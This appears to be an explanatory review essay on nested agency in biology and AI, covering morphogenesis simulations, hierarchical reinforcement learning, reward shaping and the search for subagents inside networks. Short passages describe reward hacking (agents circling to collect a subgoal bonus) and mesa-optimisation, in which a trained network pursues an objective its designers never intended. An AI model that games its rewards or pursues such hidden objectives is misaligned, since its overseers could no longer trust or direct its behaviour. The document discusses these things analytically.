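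Suppose 1,000 people want to leave a stadium through one gate. If they push, they jam and only one gets out per second, so it takes almost 17 minutes for everyone to leave. If they take turns, two get out per second and everyone is out in half the time. The orderly crowd has more agency than the jammed one, although each person still wants the same thing. If stewards impose the order, it is less clear that the agency belongs to the crowd, and Watson considers limiting the definition to systems that can acquire their organisation themselves. He describes a model in which self-interested agents do this by changing how much attention they pay to one another, which increases their total benefit.

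The definition has the advantage that an experimenter can apply it by keeping the parts, changing how they are connected and measuring what they achieve. But someone first has to specify what the parts are trying to do, and Watson accepts that a different choice can change the conclusion. The definition also measures success by the interests of the parts, so an army that wins a war by sacrificing most of its soldiers might score badly even if it pursues its goal very effectively. Formal theories of agents made of agents directly address such conflicts between a whole and its parts.

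### What "the tissue steers its cells" can mean

The strongest reading of the phrase is that a tissue makes its cells do things that their own states and surroundings would not. Nothing in the frog or flatworm experiments supports this, and Levin's theory does not depend on it. The weakest reading is that describing the tissue is only a convenient way to summarize its cells. That would be too weak if changing a voltage pattern reliably changed the anatomy regardless of the cells' finer details. A complete list of cell states would predict the outcome, but it would not by itself show which differences between the cells mattered.

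Only the interventionist version of the claim that the higher level is a cause in its own right holds up. On this view, a tissue steers its cells if some tissue-level variable affects what they build, if different ways of producing the same value of that variable have the same effect, and if the variable responds to the tissue's distance from its target. McShea's upper direction does not require the last condition.

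Someone who accepts this version can also accept a complete account of the same events in terms of cells or molecules. They must predict that an untried way of producing the same voltage pattern will lead to the same anatomy. They must also accept that air temperature is a cause in exactly the same sense when it trips a thermostat. Air has no goals, so showing that a tissue's voltage pattern is a real cause would not be enough to show that the tissue has a goal.

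## What simulations and formal models of nested competence show

In a simulation, unlike in an embryo, researchers know exactly what rule each cell follows, so they can check whether anything measures how far the whole is from its target and steers the cells accordingly. Levin and his colleagues, however, built several of their simulations mainly to study how competent cells affect evolution.

### Easier search, hidden genes

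Levin suggests that evolution could gain from tissues that repair a displaced mouth. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that nine in ten of the mutations that improve an animal's eyes also displace its mouth, and that a displaced mouth is fatal. Without repair, only 10% of the improvements survive. If the tissues can put the mouth back in eight cases out of ten, 82% survive, so evolution has about eight times as many improvements to work with at the same mutation rate.

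The cost is that selection, which acts on bodies, can no longer see how good the genes are. Let *e* be the distance by which the genes misplace the mouth, and let the tissues correct a fraction *c* of it. If the loss of fitness grows with the square of the remaining error, it is

loss = s(1 − c)²e²,

where *s* sets how much errors matter. When *c* is 0.9, the mutation does a hundredth of the harm. But an animal whose genes put the mouth in the right place also has only a hundredth of its former advantage, so faulty genes can build up behind the correction.

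*Darwin's agential materials* describes evolution as a ratchet that keeps increasing the competence of cells. Genes that are hidden from selection could help drive this, because selection can still act on differences in how well tissues correct errors. Levin also argues that evolution mainly searches among signals that change what cells do, which is much easier than searching through every detail of the genome.

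The argument has a limit, because a tissue that cancels 90% of any change to the mouth's position also cancels 90% of a helpful change. Correction makes it easier to improve the rest of the body, but the mouth can move to a better place only if a mutation changes the target or weakens the correction.

### Flags that assemble themselves

Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024), in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, studied these effects on a grid of eight by eight cells that had to form the Czech flag. Each cell holds four numbers. Three stand for blue, white and red, and the largest of these determines the cell's colour. The fourth is free for signalling. All the cells run the same small neural network, which has fewer than 200 adjustable parameters. At each of 25 steps, a cell's numbers change according to

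c(t + 1) = c(t) + a(t) + ξ,

where *a* is the change that the network proposes and *ξ* is random noise. The network processes the states of the cell and its neighbours separately and then averages the results, so a cell cannot tell its neighbours apart or even distinguish their states from its own.

The genome consisted of the network's parameters and the cells' 256 starting numbers. An evolutionary algorithm scored the flags that different genomes produced and used the best genomes to generate new ones, for up to 2,000 generations. The cells never received the score.

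Hartl and colleagues defined competence as the probability that a cell carries out the change its network outputs, and set it at five levels from 0 to 100%. At 0% the cells are passive, so the starting numbers must already encode the flag. They also varied the noise from 0 to 0.5 and gave each cell between one and 16 versions of its control network. They ran evolution 15 times for each combination.

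Evolution was fastest with passive cells when there was no noise, but competent cells did better as noise increased. In one representative pair of runs at a noise level of 0.25, evolution solved the task in 428 generations with competent cells and 668 with passive ones. At 0.375 and 0.5, it never succeeded with passive cells. Full competence was never the fastest setting, and at noise levels of 0.25 and above, cells that acted half the time did best. This is probably because untrained networks that always act ruin even a good starting pattern. The extra control networks made little difference to the flag, but they helped with a harder picture of a smiling face.

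The failures at high noise are weak evidence about evolutionary search, because even with ideal starting numbers, several passive cells would usually end up the wrong colour. Noise of 0.5 per step typically adds up to a drift of about 2.5 over 25 steps (0.5 × √25), which is large when the simulation keeps every number between −3 and 3. Competence helps here by correcting errors during growth. The runs without noise isolate its effect on search. Passive cells did better in those runs, though Hartl and colleagues point out that the noiseless task is very simple for evolution.

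Changing the target gives better evidence that competence eases search. After populations had evolved to match the Czech flag, highly competent ones could adapt to a plain one-colour flag in about ten generations and to some two-colour flags in about 20. Evolution from random genomes had taken well over 100 generations. Populations with little competence adapted more slowly.

The simulation also shows how competence masks the quality of the genes. Hartl and colleagues took evolved genomes, switched off the cells' actions and scored the starting pattern alone. It scored far below the finished flag throughout the run. It did improve slowly, because genomes earned a small bonus for every step at which the flag was complete, and a better start completes it sooner. Selection can therefore still act on some of the quality of the genes if it rewards speed. As the starting patterns improved, the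 cells became less resistant to noise, which is evidence against the idea that competence can only increase.

In other runs, competence itself could evolve. It usually rose close to its maximum in noisy conditions and disappeared without noise. One lineage evolved without noise but kept full competence. When the researchers later added noise of 0.25, its flag still held for at least 25 steps.

The researchers built in the grid, the target flag and the scoring. The signalling between cells emerged, and evolution came to rely on it. No higher level steers the cells, because nothing in the grid records how complete the flag is and the global score only selects among genomes after growth has finished. The pattern does recover from disturbances, so one can say the grid has a goal in the cybernetic sense, with a setpoint that would be spread across the network's parameters and the starting numbers.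 Hartl and colleagues describe their model as shallow, with a fixed hierarchy, and plan to add more layers.

### Numbers that sort themselves

*Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) uses a much simpler system, with no neural networks or evolution. It adapts textbook sorting algorithms so that each number in the list moves itself, as a model of organs taking their places along a body.

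Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under the insertion rule, a number moves left past larger numbers once everything to its left is in order. Under the selection rule, each number starts with the far left as its target position. If the number at the target position is larger, the two swap. Otherwise, the target moves one place right.

All three rules sorted lists of 100 numbers. Zhang and colleagues then made some numbers unable to move, and counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one to its left. The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than the textbook versions, in which one central procedure moves everything.

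| Immovable numbers | Average errors, bubble rule | Average errors, selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Simple counting explains these figures. Under the bubble rule, nothing can move past an immovable number, so the stretches on either side sort separately, usually leaving one error on each side. Under the selection rule, numbers can jump over it, so the rest of the list ends up in order and only the immovable number is out of place. The lists tolerate damage because the working numbers keep following their rules, without anything detecting the damage.

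Zhang and colleagues were more surprised by what they call delayed gratification. They measured order as the share of numbers larger than the one to their left, and found that this share sometimes fell before rising further. They compare this to Romeo going round the wall. Their index of delayed gratification is the gain after a fall minus the fall, divided by the fall. For the bubble rule, the index rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.37 with three. They interpret this increase as more backtracking in response to obstacles.

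The backtracking disappears if progress is measured differently. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has only one neighbouring pair in order. But among all pairs, including those that are not neighbours, the number in the wrong order falls from three to two. Every swap under the bubble or insertion rule reduces this total by exactly one, whether or not some numbers are broken. By this measure the list, unlike Romeo, never moves away from its goal. A higher index also does not necessarily mean more backtracking, because the index can rise when the falls get smaller.

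The third surprise came from lists in which different numbers followed different rules. These lists still sorted themselves, but numbers with the same rule tended to cluster along the way, even though nothing in the program lets a number detect another's rule. The share of neighbours with matching rules started at 50%, peaked at 72% in the mix of bubble and selection, and returned to 50% once the list was in order.

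The effect is smaller than it first appears. In control runs, where numbers labeled as following different rules all followed the same one, the peaks were between 57% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that clusters form because numbers with a more efficient rule reach their places first. This could group numbers by rule even if no rule favored neighbors of the same kind. To test the explanation, they used repeated values, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clusters lasted in the mixes that included the selection rule, which needs fewer swaps, but not in the mix of bubble and insertion, which are about equally efficient.

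Zhang and colleagues also suggest that such clustering can be directed toward a particular level. One could test this by scattering the clusters halfway through and checking whether clustering returned to the same level.

They accept that everything in the lists follows from the rules, but argue that researchers still need experiments to discover what the rules will do. This is a reasonable case for studying simple systems, but it does not show that the lists have goals beyond the order built into each rule. A plainer description explains the tolerance of damage and the clustering equally well, and the supposed detours better. The model also has no higher level. It does lead to a prediction about real animals. If someone mixed stem cells from two flatworm species in one body, the cells should form patches, even if they did not stick better to their own kind.

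### A face that loses its eyes

Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2025), in *Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness*, used the cells of the flag model to study what happens after a body is complete. Cells on a 16-by-16 grid evolved to form a smiling face. The evolutionary algorithm scored only the first 35 steps, and the researchers then ran the simulation for 1,500 steps. The face usually formed within about 20 steps. Many faces later lost one or both eyes, often after 600 to 900 steps, and a few lost the mouth, but the round outline survived.

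Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude that ageing begins when cells have reached their goal and have no new one to pursue. On this view, damage speeds up ageing but is not its main cause. They tested four kinds of damage, each increasing over 1,000 steps:

- **Noise** rose from 0 to 1, and the face collapsed at about step 400.
- **Reliability** fell until the cells no longer acted. The face lasted until about step 800, when cells were carrying out fewer than 1% of their proposed changes.
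- **Links between neighbours** closed one by one. The face deteriorated rapidly from about step 500, when half were closed.
- **Random changes to the network** had mixed effects. Many faces lasted all 1,000 steps, while others failed early.

The simulation shows that a body can decline simply because evolution never selected for keeping it in good condition. It does not show cells losing a goal, because the cells have no clock and follow the same rule before and after step 35, when the scoring ends. This is close to the biologist Peter Medawar's 1952 idea that selection has little effect on what happens to animals late in life.

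Pio-Lopez and colleagues also say the decline happens without noise, but their standard runs include noise of 0.125 at every step. In the landscape picture, a face with eyes may sit in a shallow hollow, and noise may eventually push it over the ridge. This would explain why different faces lose their eyes at different times. Running the same cells without noise would show whether the rule alone destroys the eyes.

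The researchers also measured active information storage, which is how much a cell's past helps predict its next state. It stayed high where the eyes had been, and they argue from this that the tissue keeps a memory of its lost eyes. But the measure can also be high simply because a cell has changed type. If a cell is an eye cell for the first half of a run and a face cell for the second, its next state has one bit of uncertainty, and its previous state removes nearly all of it, so the cell scores almost one bit. A cell that was always a face cell scores zero because its state has no uncertainty to remove. The high values could therefore mark where the eyes were without containing any information that could rebuild them.

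The repair experiments are more impressive. Whenever fewer than 60% of an organ's cells were correct, the researchers reset cells to their starting states. Resetting the whole organ helped only briefly, but resetting just the incorrect cells about five to 15 times restored the face for the rest of the run. When they also reset the cells around the eyes, five or six interventions were enough on average.

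However, the researchers found the incorrect cells from outside the tissue, by comparing the whole face with the target. The genome also specified each cell's starting state by location, so the repair did not depend on memory in the ageing tissue. The cells contributed local rules that could complete a partly restored eye and maintain it.

### Bennett's argument about layers

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) gives a mathematical argument for letting the lower levels of a system adapt. Bennett considers a system more intelligent if it needs less data and energy to adapt. An animal's cells and organs adapt, as does the whole animal, but most AI systems adapt only in their software while the hardware stays fixed. In the latest version of the paper, from January 2026, he argues that this fixed hardware limits how efficiently AI can adapt.

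The argument uses the following terms:

- A **program** is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which a robot's arm is raised.
- A layer's **vocabulary** is the finite set of programs it can express.
- A **statement** is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
- A **policy**, *π*, is a statement that the layer commits to. Its extension, Ext(π), contains every statement that includes it.
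- The **weakness** of a policy is the number of statements in its extension. A weaker policy leaves more options open.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only two programs, "arm raised" and "hand open". A statement can include neither, either one alone, or both, so there are four statements. A policy that commits to nothing has a weakness of four. Committing to "arm raised" reduces this to two, and committing to both reduces it to one.

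The next layer up gets its vocabulary from the options that the lower policy leaves open. If the lower policy has a weakness of *n*, the upper layer has at most *n* programs, which can form at most 2ⁿ statements. Let *O* be the set of correct outputs for a task at the upper layer. Bennett defines the task's utility, *ε*, as the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of outputs in *O*. That policy's extension cannot contain more statements than the layer has, so

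ε + |O| ≤ 2^|Ext(π)|,

where *π* is the policy of the lower layer. Bennett calls this the Law of the Stack. For the robot, the ceiling is 16 if the lower layer commits to nothing, four if it commits to a raised arm, and two if it commits to both programs.

The theorem follows from the definitions, but its count includes redundant statements. The 16 statements in the example describe only four distinct sets of states. Counting only distinct sets would lower the ceiling, but a stricter policy at the lower layer would still leave less available to the upper layer.

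There is a larger gap between the theorem and the conclusion about AI. The theorem limits how much a lower layer may commit to, but doesn't require that layer to be able to change. A general-purpose chip has a fixed instruction set but leaves open which software runs on it, whereas a cell may adapt constantly within a narrow range. The ceiling also rises very quickly, exceeding 10³⁰ with 100 options open in the lower layer. Showing that fixed hardware holds AI back would require evidence that real systems come close to their ceilings.

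Bennett also argues that an adaptable lower layer can give the upper layer a better vocabulary for the task. This is plausible, and engineers use reconfigurable chips for some tasks. But this argument is separate from the theorem and needs evidence about particular tasks. Bennett does not extend his claim to all possible AI, and he proposes experiments that vary which layers can adapt.

Treating weakness as adaptability is another assumption. Bennett supports it with earlier experiments in which a system that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110 to 500%. He also extends the theorem to free energy, a quantity that living things minimise, according to a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. If 1,024 futures would keep a system alive and its policy leaves 256 of them open, its free energy is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 256, or two bits. A strict lower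 layer limits how many of these futures can stay open, which sets a minimum on free energy. This calculation treats every survivable future as equally good, which Bennett acknowledges is a simplified stand-in for natural selection.

In this framework, control from above takes the form of restrictions on what the parts may do. Suppose one part can follow policies A, B or C, and another can follow B, C or D. They can cooperate on B or C. If a rule then forbids B to the first part and C to the second, they have no policy in common, although each can still act alone. Bennett calls this breakdown "cancer-like", but only as an analogy. The framework has no feedback loop that tightens or loosens the restrictions according to how well the whole is doing, so it does not model steering in Levin's sense.

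The breakdown in Bennett's example also differs from Levin's account of cancer. In Levin's account, cells leave the larger loop because they have lost their connections to it, which suggests reconnecting them. In Bennett's example, the parts separate because control over them is too strict, which suggests relaxing the rules.

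## Managers and workers in reinforcement learning

Since the early 1990s, engineers have built programs in which a higher level sets goals for the parts. The flag-building cells and the self-sorting lists had no such level. Most of this work has been in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns the most reward over time. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below one, for each step of delay.

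When rewards are rare, an agent may have to get hundreds of actions right before it learns anything. One remedy is to let one part of the program set easier goals for another.

### A manager that pays for obedience

In an early design, *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton divided a maze of 32 by 32 squares into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and put a "manager" in charge of each region. A manager can order the level below to move into a neighbouring region or to search for the goal inside the current one, but only the lowest level moves the agent.

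Dayan and Hinton call their first rule reward hiding. A manager rewards the worker below it for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was good. A worker ordered to go east earns a reward for doing so even if the goal lies to the west, and earns nothing if it disobeys and happens to reach the goal. Their second rule is information hiding. A worker receives its own order but not the order its manager is trying to fulfil, and the manager does not track the worker's detailed route.

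Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent before the top level has found the goal. In the maze, the feudal system learned more slowly at first than a "flat" learner, because it wasted many moves on orders it could not carry out. Later it learned much faster. It also learned much faster after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the workers already knew how to get from one region to another. Dayan and Hinton had done little to tune either system, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The design also has drawbacks. Each worker has to learn to obey every order it might receive, including useless ones, and the fixed regions sometimes led the agent into a detour.

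A manager, like the slower loop in Powers's soldier, sets a target and leaves the level below to reach it. Information hiding also has a biological counterpart. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe the goal of building a limb as incomprehensible to the cells that build it.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined a more general building block, the option, which consists of a start condition, a policy and a stopping rule. An option for opening a door might be available only when there is a door, contain a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stop when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

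Their main example is a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, in which a move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They supplied options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. When the goal was itself a doorway, a planner using these options found the best route from every square in two rounds of calculation. In two rounds, a planner using single moves found routes only from squares within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner also needed single moves, because the doorway options alone could not reach it.

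Every option is a subroutine, because something else starts it and it returns control when it stops. Whether it is also a subagent depends on its policy. An option that plays a fixed list of moves doesn't correct for errors. A doorway option bases each move on the agent's current square, so after a slip it moves toward the doorway from the agent's new square. It has a goal in the cybernetic sense but does poorly on James's test, because if someone built a wall across its route, its fixed policy would keep pushing against the wall.

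A feudal worker does better on the test if it is still learning. It gets no reward for pushing against the wall, so it would eventually try another way round. This makes it a clearer case of a subagent, although its manager sets its goals.

### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

A designer can also help a learner by adding rewards for progress. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of addition is always safe, a result that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains step by step. Give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′* the amount

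F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Any policy that is best under the new rewards is then also best under the old ones, and vice versa.

The theorem holds because the additions cancel along any route. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but it comes a step later, so discounting makes this γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero where the task ends, the additions total −Φ(s₀) on every route, so they cannot affect which route is best.

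A corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, shows how this can speed up learning. The agent starts on square 0 and can move left or right, though moving left from square 0 leaves it there. Entering square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each move from each square, starting at zero. It takes the move with the higher estimate, or chooses at random if they are equal. After each move, it replaces that move's estimate with the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate at the new square, where γ is 0.9.

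Without shaping, the agent wanders at random in its first run, which takes 20 moves on average. It learns only that moving right from square 3 is good. Each later run extends this knowledge by one square, so the next three runs take 13, 8 and 5 moves on average. After that the agent always takes the shortest route of four moves.

Now let the potentials of squares 0 to 3 be 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and let square 4 have a potential of zero. Every move to the right then gives a reward of zero. From square 0, for example, the reward is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and from square 3 the goal's reward of 1 cancels the loss of potential. Every move to the left gives a negative reward, so the agent tries going left at most once from each square. Its first run takes about eight moves on average, and it can waste at most seven moves in total across all its runs.

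These potentials work so well because they are the true values of the squares, which a designer would not normally know. In Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, rough guesses based on the distance to the goal were enough to speed up learning on larger grids. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial estimates.

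### A bonus that makes the worker circle

A less careful designer might treat square 2 as a subgoal and pay a bonus of 0.5 every time the agent enters it. Going straight to the goal would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.729, or about 1.18. Stepping back and forth between squares 1 and 2 for ever would be worth

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) ≈ 2.37.

The best policy now never reaches the goal. In this corridor, any bonus above about 0.19 has that effect.

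Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 while training a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Turning the bonus into a potential solves the problem. If square 2 has a potential of 0.5 and the other squares have none, entering it adds 0.45 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 0.5. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.45 at the time of entry, and the round trip gains nothing. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, describes a partial converse to the theorem. The converse is roughly that, under an assumption about the environment, no other form of added reward carries the same guarantee. A plain bonus of 0.1 would do no harm in this corridor, but only because it happens to be small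 enough.

### Shaping compared with biological steering

A potential is like height in a landscape. A ball cannot roll downhill all the way round a loop, and an agent cannot gain extra reward by going in a loop if that reward depends only on changes in potential. Shaping does less than the steering Levin describes, in which a tissue tilts the landscape until one hollow disappears and its cells end up somewhere else. Shaping is more like lowering the ridge between two hollows, which changes only how long the journey takes.

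The feudal manager is the better comparison for the higher levels of a body, because each of its orders changes which policy is best for the worker. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes those levels as deforming the energy landscapes of their subsystems. Like a cell, a feudal worker serves a larger goal without any information about it. However, the worker learns to maximise its total future reward, so it can discover loopholes, such as circling, that a cell following a slope would not.

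Shaping also makes it harder to infer a part's goal from its behaviour. In the corridor, the shaped and unshaped agents end up taking the same four moves, though their rewards differ. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data.

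### Hierarchies that programs learn

Dayan and Hinton drew the regions of their maze by hand, and Sutton and his co-authors supplied the doorway options. More recent programs find their own subgoals. Lintunen and Machado (2026) built one such agent, Wayfarer, to play video games in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Wayfarer learns features of the screen that change slowly during play and are related to its own actions. These features tend to separate regions of the game that are hard to travel between. For each feature, Wayfarer trains one option to raise its value and another to lower it. The reward is the change in the feature's value, so a round trip earns nothing apart from the effect of discounting.

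Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version without options on ten especially hard Atari games. After 100 million frames of play, options raised the median score by a factor of 2.51 and the mean by a factor of 1.21. After 200 million frames, Wayfarer outperformed two established flat agents and roughly matched DreamerV3, a flat agent that learns from imagined play. No agent achieved a positive score in *Pitfall!*.

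Some of Wayfarer's options look like subagents. One travels right through *Pitfall!*, jumping over holes and climbing back out whenever it falls in. In *Private Eye*, a single option led the player to a gun that takes about 600 correctly ordered single actions to reach. The top level chooses which option to run but does not change the goal that option pursues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent used options mostly in newly discovered rooms and went back to single actions as the rooms became familiar. It seems to have learned a flat policy from the experience it gathered by using the options.

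The choice of subgoals also matters. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) presents options whose subgoals depend only on the relevant part of an image. On three tasks, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reports better results than both flat learners and a similar hierarchy whose subgoals covered the whole image.

### Subgoals inside a sequence model

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series, as a language model predicts the next piece of text. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained such models to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some of the agents moved on a grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots. The data did not label the agents' destinations, but a simple classifier could identify the current destination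 from the grid model's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the model processed more of the journey.

The researchers then froze each model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to adjust its activity halfway through the layers. If *e* is the activity at that point, the metacontroller replaces it with

e + Ue,

where *U* is a matrix that it can hold constant for many steps. With the robot, the metacontroller learned to change *U* almost exactly when the destination changed. Holding one *U* amounted to an order such as "go to blue", while the frozen model worked out the individual joint movements.

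Kobayashi and colleagues tested the system on longer journeys with the destinations in new orders, and rewarded it only for completing a whole journey. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed, because the model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing a journey by random sampling. Learning which *U* to apply succeeded in a large share of attempts. An older hierarchical method failed, and so did versions that changed *U* at every step or trained both networks together from the start. The last failure suggests that the lower level had to become competent before a higher level could learn to steer it.

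Of these designs, this one most resembles steering by deformation. A sustained signal changes what the frozen model tends to do, and the model handles the details. But Kobayashi and colleagues added the controller themselves and chose tasks made of separate subgoals, and the test journeys reused subgoals from training. For this reason, they urge caution about the size of the advantage. They leave larger models to future work.

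### Why flat systems often do as well

Sutton and colleagues note that an agent using only single actions can ultimately perform as well as one that also has options. A hierarchy can therefore only make a good policy easier to find, and there may be simpler ways to do that.

Option-critic, a 2017 method, learns options directly from the task's reward. Its best-known result is that agents in the four-room grid reach the goal faster when they have more options. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) forced every option to stop after a single move, so that no option lasted longer than an ordinary action. The benefit of having more options hardly changed.

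They traced the benefit of extra options to a fault in learning. The method's updates are so large that an option can get stuck on the first move that looks good in a given square. In one version of the task, a typical option was stuck on a wrong move in about 59% of squares, however many options the agent had. The extra options still helped by acting as spares, because the chance that every option was wrong in the same square fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

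Liu and Jing then took half-trained agents and made some of them choose 10% of their moves at random for the rest of training. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal in a later test without those random moves.

| Number of options | No random moves in training | Random moves in second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

One option with better exploration did as well as eight without it. This undermines the usual explanation of option-critic's success, but it doesn't apply to every hierarchy. In Kobayashi and colleagues' tasks, keeping the same order for many steps was essential. Agents in those tasks almost never completed a journey by trying single moves, whereas the four-room grid is small enough for an agent to find the goal that way.

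Exploration cannot explain the advantage of hierarchies that learn from fixed recordings, since those programs do not explore. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied a leading method of this kind called HIQL, in which an upper level picks a nearby subgoal and a lower level chooses actions to reach it. Part of its advantage comes from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving one step closer to a goal 1,000 steps away raises its discounted value by only about 0.0000004, which is small enough for errors in the learned values to obscure. For a subgoal 20 steps away, the increase is about 0.008. Recordings also contain many more good examples of reaching nearby places than distant ones.

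Zhou and Kao kept these advantages without the hierarchy. They first trained a policy to reach nearby subgoals, then trained a single flat policy to imitate it whenever a subgoal lay on a good route to the final goal. The flat policy outperformed HIQL on 14 of 20 datasets and trailed it by no more than three percentage points on the other six. In the hardest maze for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. One reason is that the flat policy needs subgoals only during training, while HIQL's upper level has to generate suitable ones as the program runs, which is difficult when a subgoal describes the position of a whole humanoid body.

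A body cannot easily drop its upper levels. Dayan and Hinton observed that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the order from two levels up. But if workers bypassed every manager, each would face a problem as large as the whole task. A modern neural network can often handle a problem of that size, since it can take in the full state of a maze at once. A cell cannot sense a whole limb, so the success of flat policies, which have no managers, is weak evidence about whether bodies need several levels.

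## Whether trained neural networks contain subagents

Dayan and Hinton decided in advance which parts of their program would be managers and which would be workers. Most modern AI systems are neural networks with no such division. Layers of simple units turn an input into an output, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are good. Nobody gives any particular unit a job, so if part of a network ends up with a goal of its own, researchers have to discover it afterwards.

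### A test for a component

The biological evidence suggests three conditions that a component should meet before anyone calls it a subagent.

1. It represents a target, and changing that representation changes what it works towards.
2. It changes its means when something blocks its usual way of reaching the target.
3. It does this for an end that differs from the end of the whole network.

A cell in a salamander's limb plausibly meets all of them. It regulates its own chemistry, can do so in several ways, and would keep regulating it if the limb stopped growing.

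The test requires a separate goal because a part can contribute to the whole's goal without having one itself. Suppose a person sets out to make coffee, finds the machine broken and decides to have tea. A part of the person's mind that kept trying to get coffee would have its own goal, while a part that stopped would only have been carrying out the person's plan.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use, so a stored pattern counts as representing a target only if it affects what happens next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined where language models keep information about words they will write later. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion, this information was present at a line break, but the models kept relying on the last word before the break.

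### Mesa-optimisation

The best-known argument that networks might acquire goals is about whole networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a process that searches through possibilities for one that does well on some objective. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good settings of the network's parameters, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. The network it produces usually isn't an optimiser. A network that labels photographs, for example, may just apply the rules it has learned. But if a trained network itself runs a search, perhaps by comparing possible plans, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

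A subagent's objective may differ from the one used to train the network. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the two only have to agree on the training data. If every dog in the training pictures is white, a network can do well by learning that white animals are dogs. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, but humans are motivated by pleasure, love and curiosity.

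A mesa-optimiser, in this sense, is the whole network, not a part of it. The network is no more a part of its training process than humans are parts of evolution. So a network could pursue an objective its designers never intended without containing any subagents. Conversely, a network that doesn't optimise at all might contain a component that holds some internal quantity steady by simple feedback, without searching for anything.

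### Planning inside game-playing networks

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without building in a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network still behaved as if it planned, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

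In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's activity at each square and predict whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that received only the layout of the board. The predictions from the network's activity usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate. In some examples, the network first planned a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. It also changed its routes when walls appeared or vanished during play.

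To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused. When they made this change in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts in one set of puzzles and pushed a box the long way in 80.6% in another. Random changes of similar size produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

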